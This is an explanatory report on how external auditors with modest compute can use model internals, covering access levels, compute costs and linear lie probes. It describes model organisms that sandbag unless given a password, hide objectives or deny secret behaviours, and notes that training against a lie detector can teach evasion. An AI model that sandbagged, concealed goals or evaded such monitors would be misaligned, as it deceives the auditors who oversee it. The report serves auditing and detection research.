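# What external auditors with modest compute can learn from model internals

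## What it means to audit a model from the inside

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system against stated criteria. An audit may check whether a hiring tool treats two groups of applicants alike, or whether a chatbot deceives its users or hides a dangerous ability. The company that trained the model, its developer, can run such tests itself, but then it is judging its own work, so governments, customers and researchers also look to external auditors, who work outside the company. An external auditor usually uses a model as a customer does, by sending text and reading replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a system of third-party audits, found that most outside evaluators have only this kind of access.

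A language model computes many intermediate numbers to produce each word of a reply, and the user sees almost none of them. Auditing from the inside means using those numbers, and the fixed numbers that produce them, as evidence about the model. It is still an open question how much an auditor can learn this way with a few GPUs (the processors that run such models) and a few weeks of staff time.

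### One sentence through a model

Suppose a user types "The ferry left the harbour at". Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single letters. If "harbour" is split into "harb" and "our", the text has seven tokens. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers called the token's embedding.

These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. An attention step mixes in information from earlier tokens, so that the list for "at" comes to reflect the ferry and the harbour, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's list separately. The layer adds both results to the list it received. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes this as

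$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the list for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is the contribution of attention and $f_i^l$ that of the feed-forward step. The lists, together with the other values that arise inside the layers, are the model's activations. Because every layer adds to the same running list (the "residual stream"), an auditor can take the list out at any depth and study it. There is plenty to study. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta that researchers often use because anyone can download it, has 80 layers and keeps 8,192 numbers per token, or roughly 655,000 numbers for the word "at" alone.

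After the last layer, the model turns the final token's list into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If only three continuations were possible, with logits of 3 for "dawn", 2 for "noon" and 0 for "night", their probabilities would be about 71%, 26% and 4%. Log-probabilities are the logarithms of these probabilities, about −0.35 for "dawn". The software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the process again. A user who sees "dawn" can't tell that "noon" was also fairly likely, but someone with the log-probabilities can.

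Every step relies on the weights, the fixed numbers in the embedding table, the matrices inside each layer and the matrix that produces the logits. Llama 3.3 70B has about 70 billion of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The developer runs the model on text whose next token is already known, computes an error (the negative log-probability of the correct token), and calculates how much that error would change if each weight changed slightly. These rates of change are the gradients, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. An auditor can use the same calculation to look for the change to an input that would most raise the probability of a forbidden reply.

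A model uses the same weights for every text but computes new activations each time. Anyone with the weights can therefore compute the activations, log-probabilities and gradients for any text.

### Grades of access

The usual vocabulary comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) adapted it to AI and added a category for information about the model's development and use.

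| Access | What the auditor has | In the ferry example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the auditor's choice, and the outputs | The word "dawn" |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals as well, such as log-probabilities or selected activations | The 26% for "noon"; perhaps the list for "at" after one layer |
| White-box | All weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune (train the model further) | Every number in the calculation, and the power to change the weights |
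| Outside-the-box | Documents, training data, source code, internal test results | The texts about ferries that the model trained on |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three. An auditor might be able to read a model's training records but not inspect its activations, or the reverse.

Other authors define the access levels differently, though the differences are small for activations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, classify observing inner activations as grey-box access and full access to activations and gradients as white-box. Brundage and colleagues likewise classify "some activation patterns" as grey-box and full activations, with the weights, as white-box. The schemes differ more on fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning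 on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and as white-box only if the auditor can also redefine the error that training minimises. Brundage and colleagues count custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access. Charnock and colleagues classify the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before they answer, as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box.

The same audit could therefore carry two or three different labels, and saying that an auditor "had grey-box access" means little without listing the signals. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) avoids this problem by dividing access into levels, starting with the reply text, then adding word probabilities, and then hidden layers one at a time, from the output end inwards.

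### The case against relying on replies

The debate over how much access auditors need took its present form in January 2024, when Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access could not support a rigorous audit. As far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of the leading models had until then relied mainly on inputs and outputs. A black-box auditor cannot try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor guesses will matter. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also cannot tell whether the model itself behaves well or a good output filter is hiding its bad behaviour. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, because language models' explanations often do not match the computation that produced their answers.

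The paper contrasted these limits with three things that white-box access makes possible. The first is stronger testing. An auditor can use gradients to search systematically for inputs that make a model fail, whereas a black-box auditor must try variations and see what happens. The auditor can also alter the activations directly, which may expose failures that are hard to trigger through text. The second is interpretation, the study of what a model's activations represent. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the paper, explains that good behaviour is more reassuring when an auditor also knows the reasons for it. The third is fine-tuning. Safety training can leave a harmful ability dormant, and fine-tuning on a small number of new examples can bring it back, so an auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the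 model can check for such abilities.

The paper's argument rests on a survey of techniques, not on an experiment comparing what matched teams found with different levels of access. Some of its evidence is also mixed. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, closed models of the time, were found by running a gradient search on an openly available model and then trying the results on the closed ones. This shows the power of gradients, but also that an auditor can sometimes use another model's gradients instead.

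Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a more cautious position later that year. They argued that auditors should have at least black-box access, which is not always sufficient, but often do not need access to the entire development process. They noted that evidence from a model's outputs is clearly attributable to the system under test, costs less to gather, and comes from methods that still work after the developer changes the design. Later experiments have complicated the 2024 argument further. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 56 models and had an automated auditor search for them. The auditor did best with black-box tools.

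### Errors, scores and known answers

Settling such a dispute requires a way to score audits. A false positive is an alarm about a sound model, and a false negative is a flaw that the auditor misses. It is easy to avoid just one of these errors, since an auditor who flags every model never misses a flaw. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that the model complies with a rule, whoever claims otherwise bears the burden of proof. The strength of evidence required determines the balance between the two errors, and choosing it is partly a legal and political decision.

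Many inspection methods produce a score, such as a number that should be high when a reply is a lie. Researchers commonly summarise such a detector by its AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest replies wrongly flagged, as the threshold for flagging a reply changes. AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest reply. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and three honest replies score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every lie above every honest reply gives 1.

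A high AUROC does not determine where an auditor should set the threshold, and it does not account for how rare lies are. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. Among 1,000 replies that include 20 lies, it will flag 18 lies and 49 honest replies, so almost three in four flagged replies are honest.

All these figures depend on knowing which replies are lies and which models have flaws, and nobody knows this for a commercial model. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, much as biologists breed mice with a known disease. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) used models trained to sandbag, or perform below their true ability on a test. These models did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. To confirm the flaw, the researchers required each model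 to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, which showed that it already had the ability.

In an auditing game, one team plants flaws in models and another team, which isn't told what they are, looks for them. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 game in which a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only send queries did not. Taylor and colleagues made their game harder by adding decoys, so that a team could not win by accusing every model. The "red team" supplied five models, some of them harmless but with odd habits such as switching languages or piling up double negatives. To win outright, the "blue team" had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every true sandbagger and at most 50% to every harmless model, and support each accusation with clear evidence.

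It is unclear how well success at finding planted flaws predicts success at finding natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that a flaw trained in on purpose may be harder to detect than one that arises by accident, and that a password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that a model develops by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues found that how they planted a behaviour affected how easily their auditor found it. A detection rate therefore depends on both the method and the models it was tested on.

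### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

To show that a model has a flaw, an auditor needs only one reproducible example, such as a transcript in which the model gives dangerous instructions. How the auditor found it hardly matters. A tool that produces nineteen useless leads and one real one is still useful, provided the auditor has time to check all twenty.

Showing that a model has no such flaw, by contrast, requires testing a broad range of inputs. Casper and colleagues observe that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions. Even a statistical estimate provides only weak assurance. If an auditor tries 3,000 randomly chosen inputs and sees no failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1 in 1,000 (at 95% confidence), or a million failures a day for a service with a billion daily requests. The estimate also applies only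 to the kind of inputs the auditor sampled. Random sampling would almost never reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Brundage and colleagues make the related point that the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for a slant. With white-box access, the auditor can train a classifier on the model's activations to tell whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do so, the model has no basis for that kind of flattery. This would be stronger evidence than any number of transcripts, but an auditor will have tried only a few classifiers, and their failure doesn't prove that none would work. Tools that look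 for lies have the same problem. Goyal and colleagues report that existing lie detectors fail systematically on some types of lie, particularly those that can't be identified from the transcript alone. An auditor who reads activations and finds nothing must still show that the tool would have caught the kinds of flaw that matter.

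## What each kind of inspection costs in computing power

The computing power an inspection needs depends mainly on how much text the model has to process and on whether the auditor must train a tool first. An auditor with four GPUs for three weeks has about 2,000 GPU-hours. Inspections range from a few GPU-minutes to many times that total.

### Operations and memory

Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A dense model uses all its weights for every token, and each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. For a model with $N$ parameters (another word for weights) and a text of $D$ tokens, the usual approximations are

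$$C_{\text{run}} \approx 2ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND$$

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, because the gradient calculation adds about twice that amount. At each layer, it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the activations that entered the layer.

Both formulas leave out the compute used in the attention step to compare each token with the tokens before it. For Llama 3.3 70B, this adds about 0.5% to the total for a text of 500 tokens and roughly doubles it for 100,000 tokens. Reading long records of AI agents at work therefore takes more compute than the formulas give.

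Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They split the feed-forward step into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Only the weights that a token passes through count towards $N$, so a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token, takes about as much computation to run as a dense model with 10 billion. It still needs the memory of a 100-billion-parameter model, because the next token may go to any of the experts.

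### A worked example

The figures in this example are an illustrative calculation, not measurements from a real audit. Suppose an auditor runs Llama 3.3 70B over 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each, or 1.5 million tokens in all. The work comes to

$$2 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{6}) \approx 2 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

An H100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, can perform almost $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, though real programs reach only part of that speed. At 40% of the maximum speed, one H100 finishes the job in about nine minutes.

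The model doesn't fit on one H100, however. At two bytes (16 bits) per weight, it takes up 140 GB, and the GPU has 80 GB of memory. The auditor needs at least two GPUs, and two leave about 20 GB for the calculation.

Training the same model on 15 trillion tokens would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, roughly 30 million times as much as reading the transcripts.

Storage is a bigger problem than arithmetic. Saving all 8,192 numbers per token from each of the 80 layers takes about 2 TB for the 1.5 million tokens. Many analyses need only the average vector for each transcript, and storing these averages takes about 50 MB per layer, or 4 GB for all 80 layers.

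The nine-minute estimate applies only if the transcripts already exist. If the model has to write them, it produces one token at a time, and the GPUs must read all 140 GB of weights from memory for each token. Two H100s can do that about 48 times a second, so writing 1.5 million tokens one after another would take almost nine hours. If the model writes 100 replies at once, the GPUs can use each read of the weights for all 100, which cuts the time to well under an hour.

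### Inspections that need little or no training

A linear probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as lying from activations, adds almost nothing to the nine minutes, because a laptop can fit one to 3,000 averaged vectors in seconds. Computing time grows when researchers fit thousands of probes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a study of tools that break a model's computation into features, used about 75 hours on an H200 (an H100 with more memory) to save the activations for one set of probing tests, and several thousand hours on ordinary processors to fit the probes.

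The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns activations into word scores, to an earlier layer. Llama's output matrix has about a billion weights, so reading one layer this way adds 1.5% to the computation for a run. Reading all 80 layers at every token slightly more than doubles the computation, and the 3,000 transcripts then take about 20 minutes.

To make a steering vector, an auditor typically subtracts the average activations for one set of texts from those for another. Using the vector takes more compute, because each strength the auditor tries requires new replies. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier auditing method that used about 100 replies to tune the strength. At 500 tokens per reply, generating them would take the 70-billion-parameter model under a minute.

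Fine-tuning on a single example also takes little computation. A hundred training steps on one 500-token text take about $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, or a minute on an H100. The difficulty is again memory. Standard training keeps gradients and running averages for every weight, which brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 TB for this model, enough to fill 14 H100s. Auditors can avoid this by training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of additional weights, while the original weights stay fixed. This reduces the memory requirement to somewhat more than the 140 GB needed to run the model.

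In a noise test, the auditor adds random numbers to the model's weights and checks whether its score on a benchmark goes up, which can be a sign of sandbagging. One random draw is weak evidence, so the auditor repeats the test with different seeds (the starting values of the random number generator) and different amounts of noise. If the benchmark has 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each, ten seeds at ten noise levels take about five H100-hours, which is still a small part of a budget of 2,000.

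### Tools that need training first

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find useful features takes billions of activations, which someone has to produce by running the model. The best-documented large effort is Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. To build it, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used over 20% as much compute as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk. Training GPT-3 took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and a fifth of that is about 44,000 H100-hours, or 22 times the four-GPU budget.

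Most of this compute is needed because there are so many SAEs. When training an SAE with 131,000 features, Lieberum and colleagues could process 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's older TPUv3 chips. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day. Saving those activations for one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took about 100 tebibytes of storage, but the team calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

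*Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's successor to Gemma Scope for Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained parameters.

Smaller projects need far less compute. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* trained transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a feed-forward step instead of reconstructing activations. A typical run on one layer took about three H200-hours, but all the runs on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, including the search for good settings, took about 300. An auditor building a tool from scratch should allow compute for the search as well as the final run.

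Larger models also take more compute to inspect. To train one SAE on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B with 8 billion tokens, an auditor would need about 490 H100-hours, a quarter of the total budget, just to produce the activations, even if the computation stopped at that layer.

Activation explainers, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, can take less compute. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs, which they call activation oracles, on about 65 million tokens. This took 10 H100-hours for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and 90 H200-hours for Llama 3.3 70B. The formula for training gives about 2 and 19 hours at 40% of peak speed, so both jobs took almost five times as long as estimated. Part of the difference is extra work, such as collecting activations from the model under study, but the gap is still a reason to treat all such estimates as lower limits.

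Using a smaller model as the explainer can reduce the compute needed. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that learns to read saved activations from a 12-billion-parameter one, so the larger model does not have to stay in memory during training. The main training stage took 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data, compared with 26.5 when the 12-billion-parameter model learned to read its own activations. The error on held-out examples was only slightly higher, at 1.66 compared with 1.60.

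Natural language autoencoders need more compute because they use two language models, one that turns an activation into text and another that reconstructs the activation from the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair trained for Gemma 3 27B. The reinforcement learning stage alone took 1.5 days on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours.

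These autoencoders also take a lot of computing power to run. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put the output at about 500 tokens per activation and consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the versions released for open models produce fewer, about 130 on average. Explaining a token with these versions takes about 130 times as much arithmetic as reading it. The 1.5 million tokens in the worked example would therefore take at least 19 H100-hours to explain, compared with nine minutes to read.

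Torrielli and colleagues looked for ways to explain fewer tokens. They generated 4.7 million explanations and counted an audit of a transcript as successful if at least one explanation mentioned the threat, such as a hidden instruction. They then trained a simple classifier to choose tokens, such as the markers just before the reply, by their place in the chat format. Explaining only 5% of tokens kept at least 95.8% of the successes on three of four datasets. On the fourth, which contained lies, it kept 81%, because the evidence was spread over the whole conversation. The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so the saving may differ for long ones.

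Attribution graphs map how features influence one another to produce a particular output. The method in *Circuit Tracing* first requires a "replacement model", in which trained components replace the feed-forward steps. The most thorough version uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to all later layers. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports training one on 300 million tokens for Llama 3.2 1B, which has only 16 layers. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours.

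Cross-layer transcoders scale badly because every layer needs a connection to every later one. With 65,536 features per layer, the transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B has about 20 billion parameters, and one for Llama 3.3 70B would have about 1.8 trillion. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) note in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google DeepMind's technical paper, that a naive implementation needs computation that grows with the square of the number of layers. They reduced this to roughly linear growth by skipping calculations for inactive features, but still trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. Once the components exist, building a graph takes little compute by comparison, and one circuit in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* took about three H200-hours.

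The table puts these costs roughly in order. The models differ in size, so the published figures are not directly comparable.

| Technique | Model size | Computing time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector, 100 test replies | 70 billion | Under a minute | Calculation |
| Fine-tuning, 100 steps on one example | 70 billion | About a minute | Calculation |
| Linear probe, 3,000 transcripts | 70 billion | About 10 minutes | Calculation |
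| Logit lens, all layers, 3,000 transcripts | 70 billion | About 20 minutes | Calculation |
| Noise test, 100 runs | 70 billion | About 5 H100-hours | Calculation |
| Transcoder for one layer | 4 billion | About 3 H200-hours per run; about 300 with the search for settings | *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* |
| Activation oracle | 8 billion | 10 H100-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Activation oracle | 70 billion | 90 H200-hours | Karvonen and colleagues |
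| Cross-layer transcoder for attribution graphs | 1 billion | 136 H100-hours | *CLT-Forge* |
| Natural language autoencoder, reinforcement learning only | 27 billion | 576 H100-hours | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| More than 400 SAEs | 2 to 27 billion | Equivalent to at least 44,000 H100-hours | Calculation from Lieberum and colleagues |

### Costs that someone else can pay

Most of the compute-heavy work in the table only has to be done once. Whoever trains a tool can release it, and later users need only enough compute to run it. Training the transcoders for *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) took about 800 hours on B200s, a newer and faster Nvidia GPU, but anyone who downloads them can repeat the paper's other experiments on a single GPU with 96 GB of memory.

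Several such tools are available for open models. Lieberum and colleagues released the Gemma Scope SAEs, and Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes the January 2025 release of one SAE for each of those models. The SAE for the larger model, Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, is a 4.3 GB file, compared with 140 GB for the model itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for four open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit-tracing tools* describes software that uses transcoders from Gemma Scope to produce its graphs for Gemma, so the computing power Google used to train them also reduced the amount others need to apply Anthropic's method.

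A released tool can often be used on fine-tuned copies of the model it was made for. Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles to such copies without further training. Torrielli and colleagues did the same with released autoencoders on 12 models that hid a secret word, and the explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of tokens. They judge that training a new explainer for each copy would take more computing power than the audit. A model trained separately from the start needs a newly trained tool because its activations encode information differently.

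A free tool may also read the wrong layer. The four released autoencoders each read a single layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted flaw, an autoencoder at that depth revealed individual symptoms but not their common cause, while one trained just before the midpoint revealed the cause. An auditor who suspects that a tool is missing something in this way has to either train one for another layer or use a method that needs less compute and works at any depth, such as a probe.

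For every model, the auditor still has to run it on the chosen transcripts, fit new probes, repeat the noise tests and generate any explanations. Shared services can reduce this work too for open-weight models. Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, offers Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's SAE over the internet, so a user can send a prompt and get back the features it activates without owning a GPU. Neuronpedia's newsletter, *The Residual Stream*, also lists free circuit-tracing software and cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma.

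The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded US project led from Northeastern University, provides more general access. It keeps large open models running on shared GPUs. Researchers use the nnsight programming library to specify which activations to read or change, send the job to NDIF and receive the values they requested. They do not need to hold the model's weights on their own GPUs. Neither service gives access to a closed commercial model unless its developer agrees to connect it.

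### From 70 billion parameters to a trillion

A dense model with a trillion parameters would need about 14 times as much compute for every run as Llama 3.3 70B. Reading the 3,000 transcripts would take about two H100-hours, which is still trivial. Training an activation oracle would take roughly 1,300 H200-hours if the compute grew in proportion to model size, and that would use most of the budget.

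Models of this size usually have experts, though. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Reading the transcripts with it takes less than half as much arithmetic as reading them with Llama 3.3 70B. The stored activations also take less space, about 1.3 TB, because the model has 61 layers, each with 7,168 numbers per token. An SAE for one of these layers would be no larger than one for Llama with the same number of features.

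The difference with a trillion-parameter model is the memory it needs. At 16 bits per weight, the weights take up 2 TB, which is all the memory of 25 H100s. In practice, an auditor would need four servers of eight GPUs each, which would use up 2,000 GPU-hours in less than three days. Storing the weights at 4 bits would fit the model on one server, but the rounding slightly changes the activations, so the auditor would be inspecting a slightly different model from the one people use. The auditor can avoid most of the expense by saving activations during one short session on the large machines, then fitting probes or training a small explainer on cheaper ones.

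## Linear probes and steering vectors

Linear probes and steering vectors are two of the least compute-intensive ways to get evidence from a model's activations. Both rely on the finding that many properties of a text, such as whether it is honest, correspond at least roughly to a direction in the space of activations. A probe measures how far an activation lies along that direction, while steering moves the activation along it, which changes what the model writes next.

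An activation in Llama 3.3 70B is a list of 8,192 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. A direction in that space is also a list of 8,192 numbers. The arithmetic is the same with two numbers, such as an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The activation's position along the direction is found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction to the activation gives (4.2, 2.6) and raises its position to 4.6.

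### From labelled texts to a lie detector

Most recent work on lie probes starts from a recipe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) sets out the steps. The auditor takes about 200 simple factual statements and presents each one twice as the model's reply, once after the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world" and once after the same instruction with "a deceptive person" instead. The auditor leaves out the last five tokens of each statement, so that it breaks off early, as in "The blue whale is the". This keeps the probe from learning to recognise false statements, so it has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

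The auditor runs all the texts through the model and saves the activations for each remaining token at one layer. Logistic regression then finds a direction $w$ and a constant $b$ that best separate the two groups. It estimates the probability that an activation $x$ comes from a dishonest text as

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $w \cdot x$ is the same multiply-and-add calculation as in the two-number example. To score a new reply of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the auditor averages over the tokens and flags the reply if the average exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

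$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (w \cdot x_j + b), \qquad \text{flag if } s > \tau$$

The probe's threshold comes from ordinary conversations, which should contain few lies. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), set it so that the probe flagged 1% of replies in Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests and answers.

### Scores that depend on the kind of lie

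In an early study, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included a model concealing insider trading. They also reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using individual token scores, pooled from all the ordinary conversations, instead of the average score for each reply. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of lies caught in a role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%. The error does not affect the AUROCs, because they do not depend on a threshold.

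The ranking results have a different weakness, as they vary greatly with the kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tried the original recipe on ten datasets of replies from Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689. When pressure in the prompt led the model to contradict facts it knew, the score was 0.374, worse than guessing. For nine of the ten datasets, however, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. The activations therefore separate lies from honest replies within most of the datasets, but a direction learned from one kind of lie often fails on another.

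The wording of the training instructions had the largest effect, accounting for 70.6% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the choice of layer. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset after seeing the results raised it to 0.797, so an auditor who knows what kind of lie to expect may do better with a probe made for it.

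The same problem appears across a wider range of lies in Liars' Bench, a collection that Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built for testing lie detectors. A reply counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when it has no reason to lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested probes on four of the benchmark's settings using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. The table compares a logistic regression probe trained on other lies with one trained on half of the data from the same setting. Both used activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The second probe had some advantage because its activations were taken after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive.

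| What the model lies about | AUROC, trained on other lies | AUROC, trained on the same setting |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, for example by claiming to be human | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows how to do a hazardous task | 0.13 | 0.95 |

An AUROC of 0.13 means honest replies usually scored higher than lies. Reversing the scores would give 0.87, but an auditor who does not know which replies are lies has no reason to reverse them. Some of the labels are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues used a model to check the labels in the multiple-choice setting for Llama 3.3 70B, and its output contradicted the label for 34% of the replies labelled as lies.

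One reason for the reversals is that a probe can learn something that merely accompanies lying in its training texts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this by making telling the truth conflict with following instructions. They asked Llama 3.3 70B for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compared the probes' scores for a correct answer in the wrong format, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right format, "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes they tested scored below 0.4, which suggests that they partly measured whether the model was following instructions. The exception ranked replies the wrong way round in two of the four other tests.

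The original recipe is prone to this mistake because its honest and dishonest texts differ only in the instruction. In another test, von Klinski and colleagues told the model to play characters such as a flat-earther. A probe trained with the original recipe scored 0.862 when the true answers came from the normal assistant and the false ones from the character, but only 0.438 when both kinds of answer followed the same character instruction.

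They then trained a new probe on data that also included cases where the instructions called for a wrong answer. It scored 0.976 on the harder version of the character test and 1.000 on the bracket test. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had designed the training data to remove the confusions they tested for, and others probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for specific confusions almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 on the harder character test.

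### Larger models and models trained to lie

Probes do not seem to get worse as models improve. Cooney and colleagues told 31 open models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia questions that the models could answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged. The original type of probe had a median score of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and tended to do better on more capable models. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, also reports that detectors worked better on larger models, in tests on Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

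Models trained to lie are harder to catch. They matter most to an auditor looking for a hidden goal, but they are difficult to build because a model trained to repeat a falsehood may come to believe it or may produce it automatically. Cooney and colleagues therefore made 13 model organisms that reason openly about a secret behaviour before denying it in the reply. One uses feminine word endings when translating a user's sentence into French, but says it doesn't know the user's gender.

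On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the original type of probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, and its AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but a threshold set on ordinary conversations no longer separated them. An auditor who can collect honest replies to similar questions from the same model might find a better threshold.

A different probe did slightly better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65. The researchers asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and applied the probe to the activations at its yes or no answer. A language model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but this method had an advantage because the researchers had kept only training examples in which the chain of thought revealed the secret.

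A probe can also fail if the developer trained the model against it. *Avoiding AI Deception* describes how training with a lie detector can teach a model either to be honest or to evade the detector.

### What a probe adds to reading the transcript

An auditor without access to activations can ask another language model whether a transcript contains a lie, so a probe's value to an audit is what it adds to this kind of judge. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) compared judges with and without probe scores and found that the scores helped a little. Natarajan and colleagues note that the study's probes also often flagged fiction and role-play.

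In a July 2026 contest, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric gave 19 teams the same lie-detection problems in two tracks, one limited to conversations and one that also allowed access to model internals. EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, an account by one of the leading teams, gives that team's final average AUROC as 0.926 without internals and 0.945 with them. The team that overtook it on the last day reached about 0.95 and 0.97. Both teams gained about 0.02 from access to the internals.

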